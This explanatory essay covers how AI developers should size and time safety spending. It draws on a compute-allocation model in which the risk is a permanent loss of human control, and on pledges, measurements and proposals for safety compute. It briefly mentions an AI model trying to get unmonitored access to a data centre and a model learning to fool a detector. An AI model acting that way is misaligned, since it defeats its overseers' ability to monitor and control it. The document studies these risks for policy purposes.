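The developer should keep spending until another unit of budget would prevent harm worth less than that unit. If the system would do 100 units of harm with no protection, the best budget is about 4.7. If it would do 1,600 units, the best budget is about 11.4. People's estimates of the harm AI could do easily differ by a factor of 16, but here that difference changes the best budget by a factor of only 2.4. These numbers would be different with other cost curves.

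If most of the remaining risk comes from a cause the layers share, the next unit of budget should probably go towards reducing that cause. A high remaining risk alone does not justify spending more on the same layers.

When each safeguard must be funded in full or not at all, the marginal value of the budget changes unevenly. In the earlier example with two threats, raising the budget from 10 units to 11 does not reduce the chance that something gets through, but raising it to 13 roughly halves that chance. A manager who considered only the next unit would wrongly conclude that the budget was big enough.

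### A model of a whole company's budget

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026, revised November) asks the same question about all of an AI company's computing power, or compute. The company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research (making models stronger), 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. Gan models a "takeoff period", in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the company's compute doubles every six months.

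The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its probability per month, given that it hasn't happened yet, is the hazard:

hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

h is the hazard from using a model of the current capability for a month, and k is the hazard from each further step in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves all later hazard. If the hazard adds up to H over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

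In the model, half of the initial rate of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company also learns by studying the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

A regulator chooses the shares to minimise the probability of catastrophe, under two limits. No capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the company. Customers may lose no more than a set percentage of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. In the main results this cap is 11.5%, or about two months' worth of services.

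With that cap, moving compute from customers to safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% if most of the extra safety work comes early. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead, it falls to 14%. Both are cuts of about 49% in total hazard, although the second is smaller in percentage points.

In Gan's results, the marginal value falls as the cap gets larger. The figures in the last column depend on the assumption that customers can use all the compute that capability research frees after the takeoff period.

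| Services customers may lose | Catastrophe, if only customers give up compute | Catastrophe, if capability research may give it up too |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% |

Within the first 11.5%, each percent of services lost reduces risk by about 2.1 percentage points. Between 34.5% and 69.1%, each percent reduces risk by 0.17 points if the compute comes only from customers, and by 0.37 points if it can also come from capability research. A large safety budget is therefore worth much more when the company can also slow its own research.

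### Where the extra compute should come from

Taking compute from customers gives them less service but doesn't delay new models. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous capability level but also prolongs the time spent at each level. At the point where Gan compares them, a unit of compute taken from research cuts 25% more hazard than one taken from customers.

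But slower research also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that research will release when it finishes. The harm from waiting for that compute depends on how much of it they can use. If they could use all the released compute, they would have 95% of the company's compute after the takeoff period, compared with 45% if they could use none.

Taking compute from customers cuts total hazard by 0.084 per unit of service lost. Taking it from research cuts hazard by 0.062 per unit in the 95% case and 0.111 in the 45% case. The two sources are equally good when customers end up with 63.5% of the compute. Above that share, the extra safety compute should come from customers, and below it, some should also come from capability research.

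The threshold is quite sensitive to Gan's assumption that the value of services grows with the square root of their quantity. If it grew with the fourth root, so that extra service mattered less, the threshold would be 240%, and research would be the better source of compute however much customers could use. If it grew with the power ¾, the threshold would be 43%, and customers would be the better source even in the 45% case. A more generous cap also favours taking compute from research. If customers may lose more than about 30% of services, research is the better source even if they could use all the compute it frees.

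The best source of extra safety compute also depends on how the company divides its compute at the start. If capability research takes more than about 64%, slowing it causes relatively little delay, and the extra compute should come from there in every case. Gan calculates from Anthropic's stock market filing that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, up from at least 62% in 2025. If all of that went to capability research, the company would be above the 64% threshold, but the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so research's share could be below it.

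### Why early spending does more

If the company holds safety's share of compute constant, it can lower the probability of catastrophe only to 57.7% under the same cap on lost services. Gan's best plan that takes compute only from customers lowers the probability to 51.0%. That plan starts by giving safety more than a third of all compute, then returns safety's share to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint.

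A simpler example shows why. Suppose the danger comes in three stages, with hazards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4 and give a 75% chance of catastrophe. A research result that halves all later hazard lowers this chance to 50% if it arrives before the first stage, 55% if it arrives before the second, and 63% if it arrives before the third. In Gan's model, customers also lose less when safety work is done early, because the company has less compute and weaker models to offer them then.

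This argument assumes that a month of safety research is as productive early as late. In the example, suppose that waiting until the second stage doubled the knowledge gained, so that later hazard fell to a quarter. The chance of catastrophe would then be 39%, and waiting would be the better plan.

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, similarly favours slowing down late in the takeoff period, when the danger is greatest and much smarter AIs can help with alignment. In Gan's model, safety's share relative to customers' can rise over time only if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive over the period. That is well below the tenfold speedup Gan assumes for capability research. If better models helped safety research nearly as much, the case for spending early would be considerably weaker.

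### What the results depend on

Gan's percentages are the outputs of a scenario whose input risks are assumed. The 75% comes from an example made up to illustrate a policy by the AI Futures Project, which said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. In the same example, the risk is 40% under strict regulation. Gan treats that 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and uses it to calculate how productive safety research must be.

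The marginal value of the budget therefore depends largely on one illustrative number, the risk that remains after the pause. If the pause lowered the risk to 30%, the risk under Gan's early-spending plan would be 43% instead of 51%. If the pause lowered it only to 50%, the risk under the plan would be 58%. In a harsher test, Gan makes safety research a quarter as productive without changing the underlying dangers. The risk is then 97.9% at full speed, and Gan's plan for this case, which holds safety at 14.5%, lowers it only to 96.8%.

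The best allocation varies less across possible safety technologies than its results do. Gan uses the minimax regret rule to pick one fixed set of shares for 13 possible safety technologies. For the ten where safety work does not speed up capabilities, this choice is at most 0.28 percentage points worse than the best fixed shares for that technology. For the other three, where it does, the gap can reach several percentage points.

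The model also treats safety as a single stock of knowledge. It does not distinguish training from classifiers or sandboxes, so it can help determine how large a budget should be but not how to divide it. It leaves out any shared cause of failure that more knowledge can't remove. If such a cause exists, later spending would be worth less than the table suggests.

### Pledges and proposals

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team responsible. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never provided the 20% and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. One person said OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year, which Quartz also reported.

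Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the pledged amount would soon have been a small share of the total, because it was a fraction of a fixed amount. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. When a budget triples, a fixed amount falls to a third of its former share. A useful commitment has to state which total the percentage applies to and for how long.

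Later proposals would set aside a share of current resources. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project suggests legal minimums for how companies divide their compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for making models stronger. The safety minimum would start at around 5%, so little would be lost even if companies misused all of it.

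Companies could misuse compute set aside for safety because most research mixes safety with capabilities, and companies know far more about their research than a regulator does. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring them to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this compute for capabilities would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies may keep their best models and methods out of published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant.

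Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload and that auditors check the totals. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. In their illustration, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and auditors could easily detect a change of that size. But if the 6% means percentage points of total compute, the error could be larger than an initial safety minimum of 5%.

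Governments have not adopted any of these shares. Six AI and chip companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and promised to monitor their models' alignment, but Gan points out that the accord does not set an amount of compute for safety research.

### What companies spend now

Anthropic has published the clearest recent figure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how the company allocates its compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that about 6% of research and development compute went to safety between 13 and 20 July. According to Gan, the estimate relies on best-effort labels for that one week.

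Anthropic's 6% is smaller than it may seem next to the proposals, because it is a share of research and development compute, not of all compute. Even if research and development took three quarters of Anthropic's compute, 6% of that would be 4.5% of the total. On the same assumption, a third of research and development compute would be 25% of the total, which happens to match the AI Futures Project's higher minimum. Anthropic would have to increase safety's share more than fivefold to reach it.

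However, compute is an incomplete measure of effort. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic says that safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A team studying how a model deceives people may spend mostly on salaries. The 6% therefore probably understates safety's share of staff and money, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

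OpenAI's 20% compute overhead for monitoring goes to running safeguards, which is a separate expense from research, so it doesn't show that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety as Anthropic. Human attention for monitoring is scarce. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and that people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority.

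Publications are another rough indicator. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort companies' research by title into safety, capabilities and other work. This measures only what companies publish, and they have commercial reasons to publish safety work more freely than capability work.

### Slow research and quick filters

Safeguards differ in how long they take to become useful and how long their benefits last. A developer can often install an existing filter within days, while a new alignment method may need years of research. Research results can protect many later models, but compute used for monitoring today protects only today's work. Gan's argument for early spending therefore applies much more to research than to monitoring.

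Suppose a developer can start one project a year. A filter takes effect at once and stops 40% of harm. A research project takes two years and then stops 80%. The two work independently, and the developer wants both in place eventually.

| Order | Harm getting through in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter first | 60% | 60% | 60% | 12% |
| Research first | 100% | 60% | 12% | 12% |

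Starting the research first lets through an extra 40% of the first year's harm and prevents 48% of the third year's. This order is better unless the first year is at least 1.2 times as dangerous as the third. If AI is becoming more dangerous, the research should usually start first, even though it has no benefit for two years.

The calculation changes if the danger will peak soon. A developer that expects the whole takeoff to last 18 months should buy the filter, because a two-year project would finish too late to help. One that is unsure how much time is left has reason to put some money into both.

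### Keeping something in reserve

A developer may also do better by not spending the whole budget at once. Suppose a new kind of attack is coming that is equally likely to be type A or type B. Each type has a safeguard that stops 80% of those attacks and none of the other type, and the developer can afford only one. Buying either now stops 40% of the attacks on average. Waiting to see which type appears and then buying the right safeguard stops 80% once it is installed. If the attacks go on for a year, waiting is better as long as installation takes less than six months.

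Holding money in reserve is therefore useful for filters and permission rules, but not for research that takes years. It is also a poor defense against irreversible harm, because the first successful attack may cause that harm. A developer can improve its chances by preparing safeguards for both types in advance and leaving only the final installation for later.

Developers can also hold a finished safeguard in reserve. Attackers can't practise against a safeguard they have never encountered, and a model can't learn to fool a detector that developers kept out of its training. But a safeguard stops no attacks while it is unused, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Holding one back makes sense mainly when the others already handle today's attacks well.

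Companies also need a rule for when to use their reserves. The AI Futures Project suggests contingency plans for events such as a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or a model caught trying to get unmonitored access to a data centre. Companies would need internal checks to make sure they follow the plans, because using a reserve may mean stopping profitable work.

IFP, a US think tank, proposes a similar rule for whole companies. If automated AI research passed a set danger threshold, policy would encourage companies to move compute and staff from that research to safety research or to serving customers. Compute can move quickly. Anthropic, for example, describes its own as "a single, fungible pool". But a research project that starts only when a company crosses the threshold will take two years, so the slowest projects have to begin before the company reaches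 it.
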